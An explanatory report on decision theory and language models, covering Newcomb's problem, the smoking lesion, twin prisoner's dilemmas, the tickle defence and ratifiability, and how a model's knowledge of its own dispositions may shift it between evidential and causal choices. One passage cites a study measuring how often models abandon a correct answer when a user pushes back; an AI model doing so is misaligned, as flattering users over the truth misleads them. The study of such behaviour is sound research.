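# Whether self-knowledge of dispositions changes how language models act on evidence

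## Newcomb-like problems and what a language model can know about itself

A Newcomb-like problem is a choice that gives evidence about a fact affecting its payoff without causing that fact. Robert Nozick published the best-known case in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. Philosophers have disagreed ever since about whether a rational agent picks the act that would be the best news to hear about or the act with the best effects. Large language models let researchers study this dispute experimentally, because they can give a model the same choice many times, run copies of it side by side, and tell it how it usually chooses.

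Suppose a prompt tells a model that a predictor has already filled a closed box or left it empty, based on a forecast of the model's choice. The prompt adds that the model took only the closed box in 90 of 100 earlier runs. Whether the model should still treat its choice as evidence about the box depends on how the predictor made the forecast. If the predictor used only the same record, the model can infer the forecast from the record, and its choice adds no evidence. If the predictor ran a copy of the model on this exact prompt, the choice can still be evidence, because the record comes from runs in which the prompt didn't mention a record. Philosophers have long asked what an agent with such self-knowledge should do. With language models, researchers can also ask what they do and whether more accurate self-knowledge changes it.

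### Newcomb's problem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the standard payoffs for Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that the agent would take both. The agent knows all of this.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
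|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected payoff conditional on performing it. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected payoff, and ignores whatever the act merely indicates. Write *a* for an act, *s* for a state of the world that the act cannot affect (here, the content of the opaque box) and *u(s, a)* for the payoff. Then:

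EDT: choose the *a* that maximises Σ P(*s* | *a*) · *u(s, a)*

CDT: choose the *a* that maximises Σ P(*s*) · *u(s, a)*

In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) trace the whole disagreement between evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) to one term, the agent's belief about the hidden state. An EDT agent updates that belief on the act it is considering, and a CDT agent does not.

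In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) calculates the value of each choice when the predictor is right with probability R, whichever choice the agent makes. For an EDT agent, taking one box is worth R × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. At R = 0.9, these values are $900,000 and $101,000, so the EDT agent takes one box. The two values are equal at R = 0.5005, and the EDT agent always takes one box above that accuracy, which is barely better than chance.

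The predictor's accuracy doesn't affect a CDT agent's choice. Let q be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Taking only the opaque box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every q, so the CDT agent takes both.

The EDT calculation depends on the *evidential gap*, which is the probability that the box is full given one-boxing minus the probability that it is full given two-boxing. If the predictor has accuracy R, the gap is 2R − 1. An EDT agent takes one box when the gap times $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000, that is, when the gap exceeds 0.001. If the payoffs are fixed, self-knowledge can change an EDT agent's choice only by changing this gap.

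The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up rich. Advocates of two-boxing reply that one-boxers were lucky in the boxes they were offered but still made the wrong choice. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supports two-boxing by imagining a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice pays more. The friend would signal "both" whether the box were empty or full, so the agent can follow the advice without looking at the signal. Philosophers remain divided. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey with 931 responses in which 31.4% of philosophers favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing. There is also disagreement about how much the predictor's accuracy matters. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, whereas Neal thinks many people would still take one.

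According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some causal decision theorists grant that a person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, since that disposition causes the forecast. They still hold that two-boxing is the rational act once the boxes are in place. Both points matter more for machines than for people, because a developer can train a disposition into a model, while people can cultivate one only slowly and imperfectly.

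Neal argues that near-perfect prediction of a human would require simulating the person's thoughts, so someone choosing between the boxes could not tell whether they were the real participant or the simulated one. A CDT agent would then also have reason to take one box, because its choice might be what causes the predictor to fill that box. Simulating a person this way isn't realistic, but simulating a language model takes only one extra run with the same weights and prompt. Taking one box therefore doesn't show that a model reasons evidentially. If the model cares about what the later run receives, it may have reasoned causally about the chance that it was the predictor's test run.

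### The smoking lesion

EDT looks better than CDT in Newcomb's problem, at least when judged by winnings. CDT looks better in the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) credit to Brian Skyrms in *Functional Decision Theory*. In this imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. A hidden lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, so smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers do.

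*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a version with a gene in place of the lesion. Smoking has a utility of 1 and cancer a utility of −10. The probability of cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining. An EDT agent values smoking at −9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = −7 and abstaining at −10 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = −2, so it abstains. A CDT agent smokes, because smoking adds 1 whether or not the gene is present. Most people who meet the case think the CDT agent is right, because abstaining gives up a pleasure and does nothing to prevent cancer. Everitt and colleagues prefer a variant in which a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and the agent decides whether to pet a kitten, because everyone now knows that smoking causes cancer.

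The calculations assume that the agent learns about the gene only by acting. According to the *tickle defence*, however, a smoker who has already felt the craving learns nothing more about the gene by smoking.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

A copy of the agent can take the predictor's place, as in a twin prisoner's dilemma. The agent plays once against the copy, which faces the same question, and the two cannot communicate. The payoffs below are from *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a research note on the language model Kimi K2.6. The agent's points come first, then the copy's.

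| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | +1 / +1 | −1 / +2 |
| Agent defects | +2 / −1 | 0 / 0 |

Whatever the copy does, cooperating loses the agent one point and gains the copy two. If the copy cooperates, switching from defection to cooperation takes the agent from 2 points to 1 and the copy from −1 to 1. If the copy defects, the same switch takes the agent from 0 to −1 and the copy from 0 to 2.

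The CDT agent defects and keeps the point it would lose by cooperating. The EDT agent's choice again depends on the evidential gap, which here is the probability that the copy cooperates given that the agent cooperates, minus the probability that it cooperates given that the agent defects. The agent gains two points if the copy cooperates and loses one by cooperating itself, so an EDT agent cooperates when the gap exceeds one half. If the copy is equally likely to match the agent whichever option the agent picks, the EDT agent cooperates when the probability of a match is above 75%.

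David Lewis observed in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem in another form. The copy's cooperation corresponds to the full box, and the point saved by defecting corresponds to the sure $1,000. With Newcomb's usual payoffs, an EDT agent needs a gap of only 0.001 to take one box, but with the payoffs here it needs a gap of 0.5 to cooperate. A little doubt about how closely the copy will follow can therefore switch the agent from cooperating to defecting without changing its choice in Newcomb's problem.

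Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT) as a rival to causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT). Under FDT, an agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in a twin or in a predictor's model of the agent. An FDT agent therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with its twin, as an EDT agent does. But it smokes in the smoking lesion problem, because the lesion does not run the agent's decision procedure.

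### What a disposition is in a language model

Humans seldom meet exact copies of themselves or anyone who can predict their choices by inspecting their brains. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that AI systems may often face such situations, because other agents can copy or inspect their source code or weights.

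A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed while the model answers. Given a prompt, the weights determine a probability for every possible next word. The program draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, write this as a policy π(*a* | *s*), the probability of output *a* given the text *s* so far. Many different texts can end in "one box" or "both boxes". The model's disposition toward each option in that situation is the total probability of all the texts that end in it.

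When a model reasons at length before it answers, researchers cannot read its choice probabilities directly, so they estimate them by sampling. Naphade and colleagues averaged a model's choice probabilities over ten runs of reasoning for each ethical dilemma. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) also used ten samples per decision, in prisoner's dilemmas given to nine models. In one condition, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of samples. With ten draws, a rate like that has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so a small shift in a model's disposition would be hard to detect.

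A disposition in this sense belongs to a model and a prompt together, so changing one sentence of the prompt may change the disposition. This complicates any attempt to tell a model about itself. The record of its past choices comes from runs in which the prompt did not include that record. Adding the record changes the prompt, so the record is accurate for the new prompt only if reading it doesn't change the model's choices.

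Sampling also makes copies of a model less likely to choose alike. Two copies that read the same prompt share a disposition, but each makes its own random draws. If both cooperate with probability 0.7, they make the same choice 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 plus 0.3 × 0.3). They behave like the perfect twins in the philosophers' story only when the probability of cooperating is close to 0 or 1.

The causal diagrams that MacDermott and colleagues draw are the easiest way to see how the choice becomes evidence. They show the agent's decision rule separately from its decision. One arrow runs from the rule to the decision and another from the rule towards the forecast, but none runs from the decision to the forecast. An EDT agent who considers one-boxing learns something about its rule, and through the rule something about what the predictor forecast. The choice provides evidence this way only while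 the agent is unsure of its rule.

Neal gives a numerical example of this. He wrote it about people who randomise, but it closely fits a sampling model. Half the participants take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half do so with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly, and it predicts one-boxing for everyone in the first group and two-boxing for everyone in the second. An outside observer would see it predict correctly 80% of the time. The evidential gap is 0.6, and under EDT taking one box is worth $800,000, while taking both is worth $201,000.

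Suppose a participant learns that their own probability is 0.8. They can deduce that the predictor put them in the one-boxing group and that the opaque box is full. Because the box is full whichever choice they make, the expected values under EDT are now $1,000,000 for one box and $1,001,000 for both. Learning this one fact about themselves changes EDT's recommendation from one box to two.

Neal concludes that in a proper Newcomb problem, the participant must know nothing that changes the probability that the forecast is correct, given the act. This rule is sensible for comparing EDT with CDT, but it excludes the interesting case for anyone studying language models, since a model may well have such knowledge and an experimenter can supply it.

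### Three sources of self-knowledge

**Self-knowledge from the weights.** A model can have some self-knowledge without reasoning or consulting a record. Researchers call this behavioural self-awareness. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to accurately describe or predict one's own learned behaviour without being explicitly trained to do so.

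A model can acquire a disposition well before it can report it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to choose products on behalf of 100 invented characters, each with hidden preferences over five attributes such as price and noise. They never trained it to describe those preferences. After 1,000 training steps, the preferences revealed in its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but its stated preferences correlated at only 0.25 with its own choices. By step 3,000 the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The questions about preferences came in a separate context, so the model could not have inferred the answers by looking at its earlier choices. Two versions of one model can therefore choose in nearly the same way while one describes its choices far better, which is the contrast an experiment on self-knowledge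 needs.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed results on whether a model predicts itself better than an outsider with the same information could. Researchers also dispute what successful self-prediction involves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that a model may forecast itself well because the model making the forecast and the model being forecast share learned concepts, without any explicit awareness of its processing. Whether the model has such awareness matters less for Newcomb-like problems than for the study of introspection, because an accurate forecast narrows the gap in Neal's example however the agent arrived at it.

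A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A model can use it to work through a choice and observe where that leads. Naphade and colleagues forbid such reasoning in their tests of self-prediction because it would let a model simulate itself.

The note on Kimi K2.6 includes a sample of this kind of reasoning from the first step of training. The prompt recasts the twin dilemma as two market stalls whose owners either hold or slash their prices, and specifies that the other vendor is an instance of the same model reading the same sheet. The model first reasons from dominance and favours slashing. It then infers from the shared weights and sheet that both instances will give the same answer, and settles on holding. The model had been given no record of its choices, and it derived a claim about its own behaviour from a fact about the set-up.

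Part of the derivation wrongly treats the model as deterministic, so that identical inputs guarantee identical outputs. Copies given the same input share only the probability of each output. The model also gains this kind of self-knowledge late, because the same reasoning produces both the forecast and the choice. By the time the model has concluded "I will hold", it has more or less decided to.

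An experimenter can state facts about a model in its prompt. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would do certain things, such as abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back. In some conditions the prompt contained only a description of the situation. In others it contained the model's own measured rates in related situations, or the exact questions they had tested it on. Kundu and colleagues gave models a *similarity score*, a number between 0% and 100% for how similar the model and the other player were. This score describes a pair of agents rather than the model alone, but it is still relevant because a high score can make the model's choice evidence about the other player's.

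Self-knowledge supplied in a prompt is the easiest kind to vary and to fake. In Kundu and colleagues' first experiments, the similarity score was not based on any measurement. The model's only evidence for the score is the prompt, and it may treat the score as true, discount it, or weigh it against how it would have described itself unprompted.

### Four views

There are four views of how better self-knowledge affects a model's choices. On the causal view, a model that already knows its disposition learns nothing further from its act, so even an EDT reasoner takes both boxes and defects against its copy. The evidential view draws on *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025). On this view, an agent that predicts its own actions as part of the world comes to treat them as evidence about agents like itself, and so cooperates with its copy. On the exploitation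 view, a model that acts on beliefs about itself gives an advantage to anyone who can learn those beliefs or supply false ones. On the inconsistency view, self-knowledge has no consistent effect, and choices vary with the wording, the payoffs and the model in ways that no decision theory describes.

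## The view that self-knowledge makes choices more causal

In Neal's example, learning one fact about oneself switches EDT's recommendation from one box to two. On the causal view, this happens generally. The more an agent knows about what produces its choices, the less evidence those choices give it about anything else, until EDT and CDT recommend the same act. Philosophers developed the argument in the early 1980s to defend EDT against cases like the smoking lesion. If the argument applies to language models, a model that reasons evidentially should take both boxes more often, and cooperate with its copy less often, as it learns more about its own disposition.

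### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey each gave a version of the argument. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains its name with an imaginary signal. Suppose an agent feels a tickle in the left little finger whenever the predictor has put the million in the box, and at no other time. An agent who notices the tickle knows that the million is there, and choosing one box or two tells it nothing more. The tickle *screens off* the act from the content of the box:

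P(million | tickle, act) = P(million | tickle)

Real agents have no such finger. Eells argued that a rational agent always has a substitute, which he called a *metatickle*: a proposition describing the agent's own beliefs and desires. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, writes out his reasoning for a gene that causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes:

1. Smoking and cancer go together only because the gene causes both.
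2. The gene can make a rational agent smoke only by giving it beliefs and desires in the light of which smoking looks best.
3. The agent knows its own beliefs and desires. Call the proposition that describes them T.
4. Given T, the gene makes no further difference to the act, so P(smoke | T, gene) = P(smoke | T, no gene).
5. Probabilistic independence runs both ways. Given T, the act is therefore no evidence about the gene, and so no evidence about cancer.

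An agent that recognises the craving might put the probability of cancer at 0.8 whether or not it smokes. With the utilities used earlier, 1 for smoking and −10 for cancer, smoking is still worth −7 under EDT, but abstaining is now worth −10 × 0.8 = −8 instead of −2. The EDT agent therefore smokes, as the CDT agent does.

The second step is the most open to doubt. Eells assumed that the common cause works through beliefs and desires and doesn't affect how the agent reasons, because upbringing and other influences on a person's rationality would swamp any effect of the gene. That is plausible for a gene but much less plausible for a language model, whose weights determine its beliefs, goals and way of reasoning together. A predictor that inspects the weights has access to all three. Eells also assumed at first that a common cause screens off its effects from each other, but he and Sober later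 defended EDT without that assumption in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*.

Jeffrey's version doesn't need a common cause. He pointed out that people act on the beliefs and desires they have when they finish deliberating, which may differ from the ones they started with. When a prisoner begins deliberating about whether to betray a similar prisoner, their own act would be good evidence of the other's choice. Once they have decided, acting adds little evidence because the decision has already provided nearly all of it.

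### Ratifiability

Jeffrey turned this idea into a rule. An act is *ratifiable* if it still looks at least as good as the alternatives when we suppose that the agent has finally decided on it. In *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, Sobel (1986) applies the rule to a prisoner's dilemma. Each prisoner serves four years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten years.

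The rule requires a distinction between deciding and acting, with a small chance that a prisoner fails to act as decided. Suppose a prisoner has decided to confess. The other prisoner is similar, so he has almost certainly decided the same and will confess whatever the first ends up doing. Confessing then means four years in prison and staying silent means ten, so confessing is ratifiable. If the first prisoner has decided to stay silent, the other will almost certainly be silent too. The first then gets one year for staying silent and none for confessing, so silence isn't ratifiable.

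Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant that helped persuade Jeffrey to abandon the rule as a general solution. In it, whatever makes one prisoner slip is likely to make the other slip in the same way. A prisoner who has decided to confess would take their own unexpected silence as evidence of the other's silence. Silence then looks better (one year against four), so confessing is no longer ratifiable and silence is. Sobel finds the variant implausible because it is hard to think of a stroke or a truthfulness drug that would affect both prisoners at once. Matching slips are easy to arrange with language models. If two copies use the same random seed, the number that fixes a program's random draws, both draw the same unlikely word at the same point.

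Skyrms (1990) gave the rule a precise form in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*. Let U(B | A) be the causal expected utility of act B, calculated with the probabilities the agent would have after learning that it will do A. Then A is ratifiable if U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B. In Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, if the agent supposes that it will take one box, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $901,000, so one-boxing fails the test. If it supposes that it will take both, two-boxing is worth $101,000 and one-boxing $100,000, so two-boxing passes. This agreement with CDT is expected, because the definition uses causal expected utility. The tickle defence is a more ambitious attempt to reach the same answer using evidential reasoning alone.

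### Huttegger's model of deliberation

Neither Eells nor Jeffrey explained in detail how an agent that starts out treating its act as evidence stops doing so by the end of deliberation. Skyrms modelled this process in the 1980s and found that the agent could fail to reach that point. In his model, the agent's probability of taking both boxes rises while two-boxing has the higher evidential value and falls while one-boxing does. If the difference between the two values never changes, the probability nearly always falls to zero and the agent takes one box.

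Skyrms represents growing self-knowledge by letting the gap shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act. The gap is wide for an undecided agent, so the agent starts leaning towards one box. As it grows more certain of one-boxing, the gap narrows until a million dollars times the gap equals $1,000 and the two acts tie. If the agent leaned any further, two-boxing would look better and it would lean back. It ends up almost sure of taking one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Only an agent that is already nearly sure of taking both boxes ends up certain to take them.

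Eells replied by adding an urge to decide quickly, which would carry an agent past such a tie. Huttegger objects that impatience isn't part of EDT, so adding it would give a different decision theory. He instead changes when the gap closes. Skyrms let it close only as the agent became certain of an act, but Huttegger thinks an agent can learn about its own inclinations while it is still undecided. He also sees no reason for an agent to stop deliberating at a tie while its act is still evidence about the box. His model therefore treats the two conditional probabilities of finding the million as variables in their own right, which move towards each other throughout deliberation.

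An agent might start undecided, with a probability of 0.9 that the box is full given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing. It leans towards one box at first, but the first probability falls and the second rises. When they reach 0.5005 and 0.4995, the acts tie. The probabilities keep moving, so two-boxing becomes the better act, and the agent's probability of taking both boxes then rises to 1. Huttegger shows that the process ends this way from practically any starting point. If the two probabilities don't have to sum to 1, the agent's final belief about the million can vary, but it still takes both boxes.

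In the model, an evidential reasoner can gradually become a two-boxer without adopting CDT. But this result assumes that deliberation closes the gap. Huttegger accepts that it sometimes won't, for instance when the agent thinks the predictor knows more about its decision-making than it does. He also notes that the gap needn't close completely, because the agent will prefer two-boxing once the gap is small enough.

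Deliberation could also widen the gap between evidential and causal reasoning in language models. In the market-stall sample from Kimi K2.6, the model treated its choice as evidence about the other vendor's choice only after reasoning about what the two had in common. What it learned from that reasoning made its own choice more informative about the other vendor's.

### Unobserved causes of the decision

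A more general version of the argument leaves out beliefs and desires. *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* (Demski, 2017) represents a decision problem as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a probability given its causes. To evaluate an act, CDT cuts the arrows leading into it, while EDT leaves them in place. Cutting them matters only if the act provides evidence about its causes. If the agent has observed every direct cause of its act, the act provides no further evidence about them, and the two theories give the same values.

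Demski then shows that less self-knowledge is enough. He adds a node D for the agent's *mixed strategy*, meaning the probability with which it takes each act, and makes D the only direct cause of the act. He assumes that the agent knows D when it decides and gives every act at least some small probability. D then screens off the act from everything further back in the causal graph, including whatever the predictor looked at. EDT and CDT therefore assign the same values, so the same strategies are stable under both. He extends the result to agents that know their strategy only approximately. As the error shrinks, so does the difference between the values that the two theories assign.

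A language model's disposition is a mixed strategy in this sense. On this version of the argument, it would be enough for a model to know how often it cooperates on the current prompt, even without insight into its motives.

Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017) had already described what happens without such knowledge. He thinks the traditional smoking lesion problem is badly posed. It assumes that people with the lesion smoke more, but if everyone follows EDT, nobody has a reason to smoke and the correlation disappears. His replacement uses robots that lack introspection. The part of each robot that holds its beliefs can't observe the part that holds its utility function. Half the robots, the smoke-lovers, gain 10 units of utility from smoking, and the other half lose 1. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every smoke-lover, whether it smokes or not, and every robot values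 its own destruction at −100.

A smoke-loving EDT robot treats smoking as evidence that it is on the list. If smoking raises its probability of being a smoke-lover from 0.5 to 0.6, the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which cancels the pleasure. Smoke-lovers therefore can't smoke much more often than the other robots, which smoke only in occasional random trials. At equilibrium, smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 times as often as the others, so 60% of smokers are smoke-lovers. They give up nearly all the pleasure that a CDT smoke-lover would get by smoking, and the hunter destroys them anyway.

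Not knowing its own type can hurt a CDT agent too. In a comment on the post, Johannes Treutlein changed the payoffs so that a smoke-lover gains 10 from smoking if the hunter is coming and loses 90 if not, while a robot of the other type always loses by smoking. A CDT smoke-lover that gives itself a 50% chance of being one values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so it abstains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke, so smoking would mean the hunter is coming, and it values smoking at about 10. It smokes, which is the better choice because the hunter will destroy it regardless. In both examples, the theories disagree because the robot doesn't know its type, but a different theory does better in each.

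### How much self-knowledge Newcomb's problem requires

These arguments don't establish how well an agent must know itself before EDT recommends two-boxing. The following worked example is original to this report. An agent is disposed either to one-box or to two-box. The predictor reads the disposition perfectly and fills the opaque box only for one-boxers. The agent's act matches its disposition 90% of the time, and the agent believes with probability *s* that it is a one-boxer.

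The agent can take one box in two ways: as a one-boxer acting in character, with probability 0.9*s*, or as a two-boxer acting out of character, with probability 0.1(1 − *s*). The box is full only in the first case. The same reasoning for two-boxing gives:

P(full | one box) = 0.9*s* / [0.9*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*)]

P(full | both boxes) = 0.1*s* / [0.1*s* + 0.9(1 − *s*)]

At *s* = 0.5 these are 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 and 0.05/0.50 = 0.1, so the gap is 0.8. At *s* = 0.99 they are 0.891/0.892 = 0.9989 and 0.099/0.108 = 0.9167, so the gap is 0.082. The table gives the values for EDT with the usual payoffs.

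| *s* | Full, given one box | Full, given both | Gap | Value of one box | Value of both | EDT takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9000 | 0.1000 | 0.8000 | $900,000 | $101,000 | One box |
| 0.9 | 0.9878 | 0.5000 | 0.4878 | $987,805 | $501,000 | One box |
| 0.99 | 0.9989 | 0.9167 | 0.0822 | $998,879 | $917,667 | One box |
| 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.9911 | 0.0088 | $999,889 | $992,071 | One box |
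| 0.9999 | 0.99999 | 0.99910 | 0.0009 | $999,989 | $1,000,101 | Both boxes |

Subtracting the second fraction from the first gives the gap in one formula:

gap = 0.8*s*(1 − *s*) / [0.09 + 0.64*s*(1 − *s*)]

Setting the gap to 0.001 gives *s* = 0.99989. The EDT agent takes one box until its doubt about being a one-boxer falls to about 1 in 8,900, and then it takes both. The formula gives the same gap for *s* and 1 − *s*, so an agent equally sure that it is a two-boxer also takes both boxes.

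An agent of this kind can reach that degree of certainty quickly, because each past choice is nine times as likely from one type as from the other. If the agent starts from even odds, four past one-boxing choices raise the odds to 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, and it still takes one box. A fifth choice raises the odds to 59,049 to 1, and the agent takes both boxes.

Khan proves that the switching point depends on the ratio of the stakes in every problem with Newcomb's structure. If the agent gets *a* in the good state and *b* in the bad one, and the dominant act adds *c* in either state, EDT is indifferent when the gap equals *c*/(*a* − *b*). Putting $100,000 in the transparent box raises this threshold to 0.1, and the agent switches to taking both boxes at *s* = 0.988. With $500,000, the threshold is 0.5 and the agent switches at *s* = 0.895. With only $1, the agent must reduce its doubt to about 1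 in 9 million before it switches. A model with rough knowledge of its disposition might therefore follow EDT each time, yet take one box at the traditional stakes and both boxes when the sure amount is larger.

At *s* = 0.9999 an EDT agent always takes both boxes, yet in the example a one-boxer takes one box 90% of the time. Both can be true only if the disposition describes how the agent behaves before it learns its disposition. A predictor could arrange this with a language model by testing it on a prompt without a record of its past choices, filling the opaque box, and then showing it the record. The informed model would take both boxes and collect $1,001,000. If the predictor instead tested the model with the record in the prompt, it would see two-boxing and leave the opaque box empty.

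### How one observation can end cooperation with a copy

A second new example shows that the twin prisoner's dilemma is more sensitive to self-knowledge. Two copies of an agent read the same prompt, and each cooperates with probability *p*, using independent random draws. The agent doesn't know *p*. Its belief about *p* is a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, where *a* and *b* work like counts of past cooperation and defection. When both are small, the agent thinks *p* is probably close to 0 or 1 but doesn't know which.

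The probability that the agent cooperates is the average of *p*, which is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The probability that both copies cooperate is the average of *p*², which is *a*(*a* + 1)/[(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *b* + 1)]. Dividing the second by the first gives:

P(copy cooperates | agent cooperates) = (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1)

The probability that the agent defects is *b*/(*a* + *b*). The probability that it defects while the copy cooperates is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which is *ab*/[(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *b* + 1)]. Dividing again gives:

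P(copy cooperates | agent defects) = *a*/(*a* + *b* + 1)

The gap is the difference between the two, 1/(*a* + *b* + 1).

With the payoffs from the Kimi K2.6 note, EDT cooperates only when the gap is above 1/2, so *a* + *b* must be less than 1.

With *a* = *b* = 0.1, the agent assigns about 81% probability to cooperation rates below 10% or above 90%. Its gap is 1/1.2 = 0.83. Cooperating is worth 1 × 0.917 − 1 × 0.083 = 0.83 and defecting is worth 2 × 0.083 = 0.17, so it cooperates.

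Now the agent sees that it cooperated in one past choice. That adds 1 to *a*, and the gap falls to 1/2.2 = 0.45. The probability that the copy cooperates is now 0.955 if the agent cooperates and 0.5 if it defects. Cooperating is worth 0.91 and defecting 1.00, so the agent defects. If the past choice had been defection, *b* would have risen by 1 instead, the gap would have fallen by the same amount, and the agent would still defect. Learning that it once cooperated makes this agent more confident that its copy will cooperate, so it no longer has a reason to cooperate itself.

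Whether the agent cooperates at first depends on the kind of uncertainty it has about *p*. An agent that considers every value of *p* equally likely has *a* = *b* = 1 and a gap of 1/3, so it defects before seeing any record. To cooperate on evidential grounds with a copy that samples independently, an agent must expect to be consistent but not yet know whether it will mostly cooperate or mostly defect. The evidential view's embedded Bayesian agents, which have to predict their own actions, also start out uncertain about themselves.

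After *n* past choices the gap is 1/(*a* + *b* + *n* + 1). The same formula applies if a predictor fills Newcomb's box after sampling one answer from a copy with a fresh random draw. With *a* = *b* = 0.1, the gap is 0.0099 after 100 choices and stays above 0.001 until the agent has seen 999 of its choices. An EDT model that had seen 100 of its choices would defect against its copy but still take one box, which could look inconsistent to an experimenter who ignored the stakes.

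A record shown in the prompt comes from runs that had no such record in their prompts, so the model should give it less weight than these counts imply. But even a heavy discount changes little in the twin dilemma. Ten past choices, each given a tenth of its full weight, reduce the gap to 0.45, the same as one choice at full weight.

### Predictors that run the whole computation

In both examples, the act depends on the disposition and on some randomness that the predictor or copy doesn't share. If the predictor instead forecasts the act itself, knowing the disposition no longer weakens the link between the act and the prediction. Suppose the predictor forecasts the agent's actual choice, slips included, with 90% accuracy whatever the agent's type. The probability of a full box is then 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing at every value of *s*. The gap is still 0.8 for an agent that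 is 99.99% sure of its disposition, so an agent following EDT still takes one box.

A predictor could run a matching copy of a language model by using the same weights, prompt and random seed. It could also remove the randomness by setting the program to pick the most probable word every time. Two copies run in either way always match, so an agent that is 99.9% sure it will cooperate still believes that if it defects, its copy will too. The gap between the probability that the copy cooperates if the agent cooperates and the probability that it cooperates if the agent defects is therefore 1, however well the agent knows itself, provided it isn't completely certain what it will do.

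Demski's theorem excludes such cases by assuming that only the mixed strategy can directly cause the act. Anything correlated with the agent's random draws must be an effect of those draws. A defender could reply by drawing the forecast as an effect of the choice, as this condition requires. CDT and EDT would then agree again, but both would take one box, so the defender would have to give up the prediction that self-knowledge leads to two-boxing. Demski later became less confident in the general argument because his framework can't represent a certain blackmail problem. Yudkowsky and Soares show that an EDT agent pays in that problem even with perfect self-knowledge.

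Huttegger instead replies that EDT and CDT agree when an agent acts *with integrity*, meaning that its choice comes entirely from its beliefs, its desires and a decision rule that it endorses. If the agent thinks the predictor has evidence about its act that it can't reach by deliberating, it must think that something else influences its choice. Huttegger doesn't claim that EDT and CDT agree in such cases, and he regards choices made with integrity as the natural subject of decision theory. Frank Ramsey had earlier gone further and held that a person's present choice is never evidence, for that person, about the past.

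Huttegger's reply works well for a predictor that has spotted a hidden urge, but less well for a deterministic copy, which has no secret information about the agent and carries out the same reasoning. A defender has a stronger reply in Jeffrey's point about the end of deliberation. Once the agent has finished reasoning, it knows its own decision and therefore its copy's, so it learns nothing new by acting.

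### Acts the agent is certain not to perform

Jeffrey's point assumes that the agent becomes certain of its choice, which creates a technical problem for EDT. The conditional probability P(full | both boxes) is the probability that the box is full and the agent takes both boxes, divided by the probability that the agent takes both boxes. If the agent is certain to take only one box, the divisor is zero and the expression is undefined. EDT can then evaluate the act the agent will perform, but it has no value for the alternative. Skyrms concludes that asking whether EDT and CDT agree at the moment of choice has no clear meaning.

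The natural repair, using the values EDT assigns as the agent approaches certainty, can't make EDT and CDT agree in general, as Skyrms shows with an example. A "nice demon" predicts which of two acts the agent will choose. If the prediction is correct, the agent receives 1 for the first act or 2 for the second. The agent is sure that the demon is right and starts out 90% confident that it will choose the first act. Throughout deliberation, EDT values the acts at 1 and 2. If the agent settles on the first act, CDT values that act at 1 and the second at 0, because the demon has already prepared for the first. EDT still prefers the second, however close the agent gets to certainty.

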